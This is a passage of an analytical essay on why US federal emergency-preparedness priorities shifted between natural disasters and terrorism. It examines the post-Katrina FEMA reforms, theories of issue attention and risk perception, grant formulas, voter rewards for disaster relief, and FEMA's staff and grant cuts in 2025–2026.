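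Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in autumn 2006. The law kept FEMA inside DHS but returned most preparedness work to the agency, including the grants ODP had run. It also limited the secretary's power to take functions away from FEMA again.

The reform also addressed one of the clearest losses of the DHS years, the decline of FEMA's emergency response teams before Katrina. GAO reports that, under the law, FEMA developed Incident Management Assistance Teams to replace them. The new teams could deploy quickly and help coordinate the national response to a catastrophe. GAO credited them with fulfilling a recommendation it had made in 1993, so Witt's FEMA had not fully solved this problem either.

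The reform did much less to change what the grants were for. In 2007 Congress confirmed that the state and big-city programmes were for terrorism, so FEMA could award the money but could not turn a terrorism grant into a flood grant. Terrorism's 71 percent share could fall only if Congress changed the balance between programmes, which moving the grants to FEMA did not do. The 2006 law is therefore better evidence that natural disasters regained organisational authority than that they regained money.

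The change also did little for frequent hazards in particular. CNA (2026), a research organisation, describes a shift after Katrina toward regional planning for large natural disasters, then toward public health during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Planning for a hurricane that devastates three states may improve a town's evacuation plan, but it won't elevate the houses that flood every spring.

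The table shows how federal priorities changed. The dates are approximate, and states and cities often had different priorities.

| Period | Dominant threat | What was neglected | What triggered the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to early 1970s | Nuclear attack | Natural disasters, at the federal level | Soviet atomic test and Korean War |
| Mid to late 1970s | No single threat | Civil defence | Large natural disasters, pressure from states and loss of faith in shelters |
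| 1981 to 1992 | Nuclear war, with some attention to terrorism and unrest | Natural disasters | Reagan's election and renewed Cold War tension |
| 1993 to 2001 | Natural disasters, including small ones | Terrorism and civil defence | Hurricane Andrew and the end of the Cold War |
| 2001 to 2005 | Terrorism | Mitigation and FEMA's response teams | September 11 |
| 2006 to 2011 | Large natural disasters alongside terrorism, with a turn to pandemics in 2009 | Ordinary floods | Hurricane Katrina, then H1N1 influenza |

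## How far do salience and novelty explain which threat wins?

Salience and novelty explain only part of the record. Hurricane Andrew, September 11 and Hurricane Katrina each came shortly before a change in federal priorities, which fits the idea that governments prepare for the threat that most recently frightened people, or for one they had no plan for. But terrorism kept most of the grant money after the public had stopped treating it as a leading concern, and Katrina did not move that money to hurricanes.

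### How attention rises and falls

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described public interest in a problem as an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first the problem exists, and may be severe, but only specialists worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that the government can fix things quickly. Next, people begin to see what a solution would cost. Interest gradually declines as some people get discouraged and others get bored. By the end the public has moved on, but the agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm usually survive.

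Bellavita (2005), in *Changing Homeland Security*, applied the cycle to terrorism shortly after the London bombings of July 2005. In his view, the first stage lasted almost 20 years, from the 1983 attack that killed 241 American service members in Lebanon until September 11, and the United States had nearly reached the last stage by the summer of 2005. He expected the London attacks to revive interest in transport security only temporarily, as the Madrid bombings had in 2004.

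Polls from the period support this. In October 2001, 85 percent of Americans thought another attack was imminent, while in June 2005, 64 percent thought the country would not be attacked anytime soon. The questions differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but other polls from 2005 also suggest concern was low. Only 7 percent of adults named terrorism as the most important national problem, and 90 percent thought an attack in their own community was unlikely.

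That same year, terrorism programmes received about 71 percent of federal preparedness grants for first responders. Downs's theory is compatible with this, since it predicts that programmes will outlive the alarm that produced them. It is also consistent with *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which reports that organisational activity peaks at the height of public concern or just afterwards. DHS opened 18 months after the attacks. But the theory is much better at explaining when a programme starts than how large it will be four years later, because a small surviving office and a grant programme worth $1.1 billion a year would both fit its last stage.

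The theory also does not easily explain why places responded differently. People all over the country saw the same pictures on September 11, yet Bellavita notes that very few states and cities, including New York and Washington, reorganised or moved money as dramatically as the federal government did. Of the 40 public officials who attended a conference panel on homeland security in spring 2005, only two called it one of their top concerns. Many communities had tornadoes, gangs or methamphetamine to deal with. A county could compare the attacks with its own hazards, while the federal government was reacting to a national event.

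### Long stability and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why a short period of attention can have lasting effects. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave most policy to subsystems, which are small groups of committee members, agency officials, interest groups and experts who specialise in one area. Policy inside a subsystem changes little from year to year because the same people meet, share an understanding of the problem and protect the arrangements they have built.

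Sometimes the common understanding breaks down. For example, people start to see a flood as a failure of government instead of an act of nature, and new committees or agencies claim a role. The issue then moves from the subsystem to the national agenda, where policy can change a great deal in a few months. Once national attention moves elsewhere, a new subsystem forms around the new rules, and policy becomes stable again.

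This theory fits the grants better than a simple rise and fall does. By the time public concern faded, the terrorism restrictions were already in statutes and in ODP's rules, so they stayed in effect without it. But the theory does not predict which threat will benefit from the next break or when the break will come, so almost any sudden change can look like a confirmation after the fact.

Focusing events are one possible trigger, and Thomas Birkland (2009) applies the idea to September 11 in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*. Because officials and the public learn about a focusing event at about the same time, an agency has little chance to play it down. Groups that already wanted a change can point to the event as proof that existing policy has failed.

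An event does not determine which policy people blame. Birkland argues that the September 11 attacks added little information about the risk of terrorism, which specialists had discussed for years, and revealed no major fault in emergency management. The Arlington County Fire Department ran a well-organised response at the Pentagon. New York lost its emergency operations centre and moved it twice during the response. The more obvious failures were in intelligence, immigration control and military planning.

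The shock of the September 11 attacks explains why terrorism rose on the agenda, but not why emergency management had to change more than intelligence did. Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and left the FBI and the CIA out of it. In New York, communications failed and the police and fire departments did not share a command system, but these local problems were a poor reason to reorganise federal flood relief. Birkland suggests that FEMA was politically weaker than the FBI and the CIA and less able to rally supporters against the move.

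### Dread and the unknown

Agenda theories assume that some events frighten people more than others. To find out why, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate many hazards on a range of qualities, and found that most of the ratings clustered into two factors, dread and the unknown. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. It scores high on the unknown factor if they see it as new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. A nerve gas attack would presumably score high on both, and a flooded basement low on both.

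*Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of attitudes to coronavirus and climate change, found a similar structure. Ratings of threat and dread formed one dimension, while how informed people felt about a risk and how well they thought science understood it formed another. People who perceived a greater threat were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it, after the analysis controlled for their politics and how well known they thought the risk was. This is only a correlation, and people give up nothing by supporting research in a survey.

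Terrorism has features that make dread worse. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2009), the risk researcher William Burns points out that an attack is malicious and that the danger has no natural end that people can see, as they can when a hurricane passes. Burns and Slovic had simulated how fear spreads through a community. They predicted that fear would be much stronger after a terrorist attack than after an industrial accident or natural disaster, and that it would rise quickly and fall slowly.

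The slow decline seems to conflict with the 2005 polls, but the two may reflect different things. Someone can stop naming terrorism as a top problem and still readily support action against it. In surveys that Burns cites, almost 50 percent of Americans in 2001 strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people's rights. By 2003 the figure had fallen sharply to 30 percent, but that still left many people willing to accept such intrusions.

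The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called a related pattern "probability neglect". When a possible outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. If someone fears a one in 1,000,000 chance of an attack as much as a one in 1,000 chance, evidence that the risk is tiny will not change what they want the government to do.

DHS's planners set probability aside because they could not estimate it. Planners who do this can end up with the same priorities as voters who ignore probability because the outcome horrifies them.

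Responding to fear is not always a mistake. Lundberg (2019), in *Addressing Terror in Homeland Security Policy*, observes that risk analyses often rank terrorism as a minor concern, and argues that they undervalue it by leaving out the fear it causes. If an attack leaves millions afraid to fly, that fear is a real harm. The argument is reasonable, but it mainly supports measures that reduce fear, which a chemical suit in a county storeroom is unlikely to do.

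Lundberg (2026), in *Event-Driven Changes in Homeland Security Risk Perception*, used online surveys from 2016 to compare concern about ten hazards, including terrorism, natural hazards and cyber threats, before and after major events. The study measured concern about each hazard both on its own and relative to the others. Terrorist attacks such as the mass shooting at an Orlando nightclub that June raised concern significantly, and natural hazards had a smaller effect. Personal experience and where people lived also affected concern.

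The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, so they may not represent the public. The events also differed in both size and kind, so it is hard to say that terrorism itself caused the stronger reaction. The result still helps separate salience from novelty, because by 2016 DHS was 13 years old and terrorism was no longer new to American institutions. If people still reacted more strongly to an attack than to a natural disaster, dread explains the difference better than institutional novelty does.

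### Does a new worry push out old ones?

A frightening new threat could displace floods and storms from the agenda because people can worry about only so much at once. The psychologist Elke Weber developed this "finite pool of worry" hypothesis to explain changes in concern about the environment. Researchers have tested it mostly on climate change, and COVID-19 gave them an unusually good opportunity to do so.

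Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The second survey came after three months of lockdown, when health and economic worries should have reduced concern about climate change. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change was real and caused by humans rose very slightly.

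When asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the United Kingdom, 43 percent of the respondents chose COVID-19 and 42 percent chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 33 percent chose COVID-19 and 55 percent chose climate change.

By contrast, attention to climate on Twitter fell by more than half. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Even the highest month of the pandemic period was below the lowest month of the year before. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 percent of the total, about 20 times the share that climate lost, so other subjects together must have lost far more than climate did.

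The survey has two main weaknesses. It asked whether people believed climate change was real and serious, which is not quite the same as how much they worried about it. And the months between the surveys included school climate strikes and the Australian bushfires, which might have raised concern and offset an effect of the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who had heard of those events had not changed their views more than others. They suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of the pool for many people. On that view, an established concern is harder to displace than a recent one.

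Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review many other tests in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, and the results are mixed. Studies in Britain and the United States found that concern about climate change seemed to fall during economic recessions, and a Norwegian study found a small decrease during the pandemic. In a survey experiment, Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about climate. But another study found that climate concern rose in several European countries during the pandemic, and an experiment in Germany found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

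One crisis might also make people more alert to others. Błaszczyk and Dyczek compared this possibility with the idea of a finite pool of worry in a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49 percent were rather or very worried about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change within three years. The war had not used up all their capacity for worry, but a single survey cannot show whether they would have worried more in peacetime.

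The hypothesis is best supported for attention. A comparison across several countries found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic, while worry did not necessarily fall and in some cases rose. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) describes the evidence for a finite pool of attention as substantially stronger than that for a finite pool of worry, and cites a study in which attention to climate recovered toward its earlier level.

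This distinction fits the terrorism exercises in Alabama and the smallpox meetings in Seattle. Officials in both places were still worried about their usual hazards, but their staff had limited time. Attention to other hazards may also recover more slowly in a government office than on social media, because grant conditions and job descriptions can keep people working on a threat after others have stopped discussing it.

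### When attention does not become policy

If attention were enough to change policy, September 11 should have changed every policy area that terrorism could plausibly affect. *Widespread Policy Disruption* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2009) tested this with about 25 years of evidence on American subsystems that deal with public risks. It examined the attention of elected officials, the volatility of policymaking, and the involvement of federal agencies. It makes sense to study these separately because a committee can hold a dozen hearings on terrorism without any law changing, and the same agency may still be in charge after a law changes.

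The terrorist threat disrupted some subsystems much more than others. It captured policymakers' attention in several areas, but policymaking did not increase in all of them. Federal agencies' involvement also changed less than the creation of DHS might suggest. May and colleagues conclude that subsystems are a powerful buffer against a shock that affects many areas at once.

To see how a buffer might work, suppose a committee responsible for food safety holds hearings after the attacks on whether terrorists could poison the food supply. The usual inspectors, companies and scientists testify that existing inspections would catch most contamination, whatever its source. The committee has paid attention to terrorism, but it has little reason to pass a bill. In aviation, by contrast, the hijackers had got past the existing security, and Congress passed a major new law before the end of 2001.

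In a companion paper on interest groups, *Widespread Policy Disruption and Interest Mobilization*, May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009) studied eight subsystems that the attacks had disrupted. Earlier theories implied that uncertainty about policy, and about who was in charge, would bring in many new groups and push some old ones aside. The researchers found little of this. Their explanation is that policymakers wanted to reduce the uncertainty, so they turned to the groups best equipped to help them write and carry out policy.

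A long series is useful because it covers years of ordinary policymaking as well as the shock. But a modest effect across many areas can hide a severe one in a single area, and FEMA's loss of grants, staff and response teams was severe. The papers also cover only one threat, so they don't show whether a hurricane or an epidemic would meet the same resistance. Emergency preparedness may have been less protected than most areas. FEMA had few powerful allies by 2001, and the grants that mattered most to local responders were new, so no established group was defending older rules for them.

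### What it means for a threat to be new

A new threat has no settled budget, no agreed procedures and no agency that is clearly responsible for it, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to start a programme. Officials can show that they are acting without first taking money or authority from someone else, and several agencies can compete for the work. Nobody knows how much preparation is enough, so it is also hard to say when the spending should stop.

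The same features leave programmes for a new threat with few defenders in the long run. Flood programmes have homeowners, engineers, builders and state flood managers who want them to continue. In 2001 few towns had anyone whose career depended on preparing for nerve gas. Grants can create a group of supporters, but this takes time, and a programme may lose its funding before then.

Novelty also depends on the institution. *Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) traces federal agencies' attention to terrorism through the 1980s and 1990s, so the subject was hardly new to the federal government in 2001, though it was new to most fire departments and many hospitals. Influenza is familiar to every doctor, but a large federal pandemic budget would have been new in 2004, when DHS was still telling cities to look elsewhere for pandemic money.

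September 11 was both vivid and new, while Katrina was vivid but mostly familiar. Pandemic influenza in 2005 comes closest to novelty without a disaster at home. H5N1 bird flu had killed people in Asia but nobody in the United States.

| Case | What salience predicts | What novelty predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | A surge for terrorism that fades with public concern | New agencies and grants that shrink once preparation becomes routine | A new department, and grants that still favoured terrorism in 2005 |
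| Hurricane Katrina | A surge for hurricanes that fades with public concern | Repairs to existing agencies, with few new programmes | FEMA regained authority, but the largest grants stayed with terrorism |
| Pandemic influenza, 2005 | Little change without a disaster at home | New plans and money | A large federal programme before any American case |

Neither salience nor novelty easily explains the terrorism grants. By 2005 public concern had fallen and fire departments had received several years of money and training, yet President Bush was asking Congress to spend more on terrorism programmes and less on all-hazards ones. Novelty could still explain this, since the work was far from routine in 2005 and DHS did not expect to finish its system for matching grants to needs until late 2008. But unfinished work is weaker evidence of novelty if planners can always find another unfinished task,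 because then the threat never stops being new and the explanation can't be disproved.

After Katrina, Congress repaired an existing agency, whereas after September 11 it had created a new department, which is roughly what novelty would predict. Salience can explain why Congress acted after Katrina, and why it did so within about a year. Salience also implies that hurricanes should have gained a larger share of the grants while the pictures from New Orleans were still fresh, yet in 2007 Congress confirmed the terrorism purpose of the main programmes. By early 2009 Birkland judged that the opportunity for major reform had closed, as the economic crisis and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took over the national agenda.

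Katrina was partly new, however. Birkland distinguishes a disaster, which a region can handle, from a catastrophe, which is so large that even a whole region needs outside help. Federal officials had plenty of experience with hurricanes but very little with the loss of a major city. Under the 2006 law, FEMA developed new response teams for events on that scale. Novelty may therefore explain some of what changed after Katrina as well as what stayed the same.

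In November 2005 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and the next month Congress approved $3.8 billion. No focusing event at home had forced the decision, so a theory that requires one would not have predicted it. News reports from Asia had nonetheless made the threat vivid. Government Executive's *Redefining National Security* (2006) listed infected waterfowl alongside suicide bombers, dirty bombs and catastrophic weather. The request also came two months after Katrina, when no official wanted to look unprepared again. Influenza is therefore good evidence that a threat can win money before it causes a disaster at home, but weaker evidence that novelty can do this without salience.

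Ordinary floods are neither nationally salient nor new, so both explanations predict that they will lose to other threats. They usually did, but neither explanation shows why FEMA prioritized them under Witt.

The opposite problem is explaining why terrorism remained a priority. In *Policy Regime Perspectives*, May and Jochim (2012) describe research that assessed homeland security through congressional testimony, the mix of agencies involved in policy debates, and the interests represented at hearings. The research found that agencies and interest groups did not share a clear idea of what "homeland security" meant, that DHS had done little to unite them, and that no strong constituency had formed among state and local interests. With so little shared purpose or organised support, the programme should have been fragile once the fear and novelty had worn off. May and Jochim call its durability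 a puzzle and suggest that it lasted partly because some members of Congress benefited from keeping concern about terrorism alive, and partly because the contracts and grants had become a normal part of government business.

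## How does political sponsorship turn attention into money and rules?

By 2005 public fear of terrorism had faded, but the terrorism grants had gained political sponsors. These included President Bush, leaders of the new department, and members of Congress from states that terrorists were unlikely ever to attack. Police and fire organisations also supported the grants. The sponsors often wanted different things, and the president lost one of their first arguments.

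### Police, fire chiefs and emergency managers

Bush planned to unite terrorism preparedness in FEMA, which dealt mainly with state and local emergency managers, but Congress chose the Office for Domestic Preparedness (ODP) for its ties to the police. Tom Ridge and his aides used similar reasoning when they moved FEMA's grants to ODP in 2003, according to *A Failure of Initiative*. They thought FEMA should handle response and recovery, while preparedness in an age of terrorism also had to include preventing attacks, which is largely police work.

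This is a reasonable argument for giving ODP the job of preventing attacks, but a weaker one for giving it control of firefighter grants and state emergency planning, which have little to do with catching terrorists. While Congress was creating DHS, members of both parties, GAO, the Congressional Research Service and several think tanks raised concerns about what would happen to FEMA's other work, but their warnings did not change the outcome.

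The professional groups split over Michael Chertoff's plan for a Preparedness Directorate in 2005. The National Emergency Management Association, which represents state emergency managers, wrote a letter attacking the department's "total lack of focus on natural-hazards preparedness". The fire chiefs' association praised the plan as soon as Chertoff announced it, and many other first responder groups supported it. So did some outside experts, including Paul Light, a scholar of government at New York University. The plan went ahead despite the emergency managers' objections.

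Money may help explain the split. ODP already ran the firefighter grants, so fire departments had nothing to lose from a directorate built around it. The state planning grant was only a quarter as large, and emergency managers' closest federal partner was about to lose the rest of its preparedness work.

### A share for every state

A programme that funds only the cities terrorists are most likely to attack will have few natural supporters in the Senate, where Wyoming has as many votes as New York. The USA PATRIOT Act avoided this problem by guaranteeing every state at least 0.75 percent of the money for state terrorism grants, and every territory at least 0.25 percent. The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico counted as states, so there were 52 shares of 0.75 percent and four of 0.25 percent. These add up to 40 percent, the proportion GAO reports for the Homeland Security Grant Program in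 fiscal 2005.

DHS gave every state the minimum first and divided the rest of the money by population, though the law did not require this. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Faster and Smarter Funding for First Responders Act of 2005* (2005), a report on a bill to reform the grants, explains that the department could have distributed everything according to risk and then topped up any state below the minimum.

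The guaranteed amounts give small states much more money per resident. If Congress provides $1 billion for a country of 300 million people and the guaranteed amounts use up $400 million, the remaining $600 million comes to $2 a person. A state with 500,000 people gets its guaranteed $7.5 million plus $1 million, or $17 per resident. A state with 36 million people gets $7.5 million plus $72 million, or about $2.20 per resident.

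In its fiscal 2005 budget proposal, DHS said it intended to move toward distributing these grants by risk, which would have sent more of the money where terrorism was most likely. Congress told the department to keep using the old method. That decision is hard to explain by fear of an attack, but it makes sense if many members cared mainly about their own states' share.

The House Committee on Homeland Security called the formula "arbitrary", but its bill still guaranteed each state a minimum. The bill would also have counted threats to farming and food, which the committee said the existing grants left out. An attack on livestock is a serious possibility, and the White House planners had included one in their scenarios. But this broader definition of terrorism risk would also have given farm states a stronger claim to the money.

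Many states passed the money on in the same way. Almost a third of them ignored differences in risk or need among their localities, apart from population, and many gave each county a base amount. GAO counted more than 87,000 state and local jurisdictions that could receive first responder grants. A sheriff in a quiet rural county therefore had some reason to want the terrorism programmes to continue.

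Recipients could dislike the rules and still depend on the money. Of the 69 departments GAO interviewed, 59 named the lack of funding over several years as one of their main problems. Officials in one locality said they could not maintain equipment they had bought unless DHS kept paying. Even a fire chief who preferred to prepare for floods would have had little reason to ask Congress to end the grants.

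The formula could have helped communities prepare for frequent hazards, since it sent money to many places where a flood was far more likely than an attack. But although it added recipients, the purpose of the grants stayed as narrow as before. The same House bill called for keeping terrorism grants separate from programmes for "pre-September 11 priorities", partly so that the new mission would not weaken preparation for other disasters. Separate programmes protect a small flood budget from a large terrorism budget, but they also make it harder to move money back to floods when the threat changes.

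### Did equipment suppliers drive the priority?

Charles Perrow suggests that business interests also favoured a focus on terrorism. In his account, chemical detectors and protective suits were commercially attractive, while money for natural disasters was more likely to pay for training, "hardly a corporate feeding place". Perrow gives no figures for this comparison and no evidence that suppliers lobbied for the change.

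The grants created a large market for equipment. GAO reports planned equipment spending of more than $1.5 billion under the state terrorism grant and more than $456 million under the big-city grant. Uncertain funding could also explain why equipment took about three-quarters of the planned spending. A police department can use a grant that may not come again to buy a radiation detector, but it cannot safely use one to hire an officer. This favours equipment even if suppliers do not lobby Congress.

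The 2005 House bill provides some evidence of access. It directed DHS to set voluntary standards for 11 kinds of equipment, from thermal cameras to vehicles that resist contamination, and to consult the International Safety Equipment Association, a trade body. But it also named 11 other organisations, including the associations of state and local health officials. This fits the finding of May and colleagues that policymakers turned to the groups best able to help them write and carry out policy. A trade body consulted about standards can influence which protective suits a fire department buys, but only after Congress has decided to fund them.

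Perrow's argument may help explain why preparedness money went to equipment, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of why terrorism took priority over other hazards. Businesses would have made money from all-hazards grants too, because companies sell boats, generators and flood pumps, and contractors build levees.

### Votes for relief but not for prevention

Politicians who want flooded constituents' votes have a reason to sponsor flood prevention if voters reward spending on it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward disaster spending, using the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness over the three years before an election, then estimated whether the president's party did better when a county received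 more.

The method compares each county with itself over time and removes changes that affected every county in the same year. It also controls for disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county. These steps make it less likely that the result only reflects presidents sending money to places that already supported them, but they cannot rule out every local difference.

Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

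Relief seemed to win votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and not when it went to local governments for work like clearing debris. This works against flood prevention, which mostly pays for shared projects. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward prevention if the money were paid directly to them.

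Preparedness spending was nevertheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage during one four-year election cycle. They assume that the work slowly wears out and they discount future savings, so each cycle's benefit counts for about two-thirds of the one before, for a total of about $15 per dollar spent.

The estimate's margin of error covers first-cycle savings of about $1.60 to $13, though even the low figure exceeds the cost. The estimate is also an average over past projects. If the government chose the most useful levees and drainage works first, the next dollar would save less.

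The table gives federal spending per person over the three years before each election, adjusted for inflation. It leaves out the firefighter grants, most of which were related to terrorism by 2004.

| Election | Disaster relief | Natural disaster preparedness | Preparedness for each dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
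| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

Relief spending grew almost sevenfold between 1988 and 2000 while preparedness spending hardly changed, so most of the imbalance between them developed before September 11. Terrorism therefore cannot be the main reason the country spent so much more on repairing flood damage than on preventing it.

Healy and Malhotra think the shift toward terrorism explains the drop from $1.59 to 53 cents, but the 2004 figure is probably too low, so the drop may overstate any absolute displacement. By Bea's figures, the state planning grant alone was worth about 46 cents a person in fiscal 2002, so three years of it would far exceed 53 cents. The study's list of programmes has no DHS code for this grant, so the money may have dropped out of the count when the grant changed departments. The finding about voters does not depend on the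 2004 figure, because preparedness still had no detectable effect when the researchers left that year out.

Relief also went disproportionately to the president's supporters. A county received about 1.8 percent more relief for each additional percentage point of its vote that the president's party had won at the previous election. Preparedness spending showed no clear pattern of this kind. Politicians apparently thought it worthwhile to direct relief, but not preparedness spending, to their supporters.

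Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute this in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) because the earlier study measured votes, not what people wanted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. Respondents preferred prevention to relief by 69 percent to 20 percent, according to Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most still wanted more prevention when the question mentioned higher taxes.

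People can easily support a tax increase in a survey because their answer doesn't commit them to paying it. Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention, and found that these passed about as often as other measures. A ballot paper describes the project to voters, but in a presidential election few people are likely to know whether Washington paid to raise the road beside their river, and nobody sees the flood that the work prevented.

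The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely notice who provides it. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found in 2022 that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Either way, many politicians want to be seen handing out money after a frequent hazard such as a flood, but prevention in the years between floods usually depends on someone like James Lee Witt, who cares about it for other reasons.

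### Project Impact and Brexit

Project Impact was partly an attempt to make disaster preparedness more visible. FEMA gave 57 communities between $500,000 and $1 million each and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote held up about 1.9 points better in counties with these grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because they could not control for other differences between the counties. The communities FEMA picked may have been moving toward the Democrats anyway.

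The programme did not last long enough for anyone to find out. In February 2001, a month after Witt and President Clinton left office, the Bush administration moved to end Project Impact. The main change was in who ran the government. The hazards were the same, and terrorism cannot have displaced the programme because the September 11 attacks were still more than six months away.

The announcement reportedly came on the day of the Nisqually earthquake near Seattle, where houses and schools strengthened with the programme's help held up well. Perrow tells this story, as do Healy and Malhotra, but they all take it from the same 2005 opinion article, so the coincidence of dates rests on one account. If that account is accurate, even a vivid demonstration of the programme's value did not save it.

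The new administration could end Project Impact without abandoning prevention, since it had its own plans for mitigation grants. The programme was an easy target for new leaders because it was so closely tied to the previous president and FEMA director, and its beneficiaries were too few and too scattered to defend it. The terrorism grants were much less vulnerable because they went to every state.

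Britain's preparations for leaving the European Union show how a sponsor can shift staff between hazards without a new disaster. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that planning for a no-deal Brexit, a departure without an agreement on future arrangements, drew staff away from preparing for a pandemic. The government's own policy created the risk of a no-deal exit on a known date, and ministers would have to answer for it if lorries queued at the ports or medicines ran short. An official who put off planning for a pandemic, which had no such date, would probably face no consequences that year.

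Some of the Brexit work, such as planning for interrupted medical supplies, may also have been useful for a pandemic. But a plan for lorries at Dover does not help a hospital separate infectious patients. The scarce resource was staff, as it was with smallpox vaccination in American health departments.

### Immigration enforcement and FEMA in 2025 and 2026

Because FEMA is part of DHS, the department's priorities can affect it even when they have nothing to do with emergencies. In August 2025, DHS told some FEMA employees to accept a transfer to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or risk losing their jobs, as Hesson and Layne (2025) reported for Reuters. FEMA later told GAO that DHS had reassigned about 125 people from the agency's security and human resources offices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another 41 had volunteered earlier that year to help at the southern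 border.

Most of the reassigned FEMA staff began returning in January 2026, and a smaller group stayed with ICE until May, according to Biz Legal Services' *FEMA Agents Delegated to Immigration Enforcement* (2026), which cites the Washington Post and Federal News Network. The reassignments left FEMA with fewer human resources and security staff, not fewer people to rescue flood victims or inspect damaged houses. A disaster agency needs human resources and security staff to recruit and screen temporary workers quickly, which is difficult when there are fewer of them.

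The 2006 reform law was supposed to limit such transfers. It bars DHS from diverting FEMA's assets to the "principal and continuing use" of another part of the department if this makes FEMA less able to do its job. In a July 2026 report, Democrats on the House Transportation Committee concluded that the administration had broken this rule. They had a partisan interest in that conclusion, and DHS could argue that a loan of several months is not a "continuing" use. Still, the dispute suggests that a legal protection is much weaker when the department's leaders do not want to follow it.

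FEMA lost far more staff through general cuts than through transfers to ICE. Its workforce fell 17 percent, from 25,134 in fiscal 2025 to 20,968 in April 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*. That decrease of 4,166 is about 33 times the number of people DHS reassigned from the two offices. Some employees left through voluntary programmes, while FEMA dismissed some probationary employees and did not renew some disaster workers' contracts.

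GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) found that FEMA had made these reductions without strategic planning and had proposed more without assessing how many people it needed. FEMA had also withdrawn its strategic plan. The administration wanted to go much further and halve the workforce, but a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that this plan violated protections set by Congress (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin defended a smaller FEMA and said that better technology would let it manage with fewer people (Heckman, 2026, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*).

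DHS also cut FEMA's grants. Between January and September 2025, DHS terminated 362 grants and cancelled about $1 billion in commitments. GAO's *DHS Grants*, published in September 2026, attributes 215 of these grants and almost all of the money to FEMA. Some mitigation projects fell behind by nearly a year. FEMA also moved funds away from certain states under a terrorism prevention programme, which GAO gives as an example of the grant actions that DHS or its agencies later had to reverse.

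In this case, frequent hazards lost money and staff mostly because FEMA's leaders in the administration wanted a smaller federal role. The president had ordered agencies to review and terminate grants to reduce spending, and he wanted states to take over more of the work of disaster response. Immigration enforcement also took some of FEMA's staff, but that explains only a small part of the losses.

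### Do sponsors simply follow public attention?

Politicians want to be re-elected, so they may back whatever already worries voters. If so, sponsorship adds little to an explanation based on salience. The order of events can partly test this, because sponsors who merely follow attention should act after it rises and lose interest when it falls.

Political sponsors usually take up a new priority after a disaster, and even an organised group with a good argument may need one before anyone acts. Bush and Congress greatly increased terrorism funding only after September 11. State emergency managers lost the argument about FEMA in the summer of 2005, then won most of it in 2006, after Katrina, with much the same case. In California, experts called the Central Valley's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but voters did not approve $4.1 billion for flood control until after the hurricane.

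Once a programme exists, its funding can outlast public concern. Congress protected the state shares in the terrorism grants for fiscal 2005, when public concern had already faded. Attention to flood protection in New Orleans, which had no such arrangement, fell quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, three years after the city flooded, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their main concern. The questions differed, which probably exaggerates the fall.

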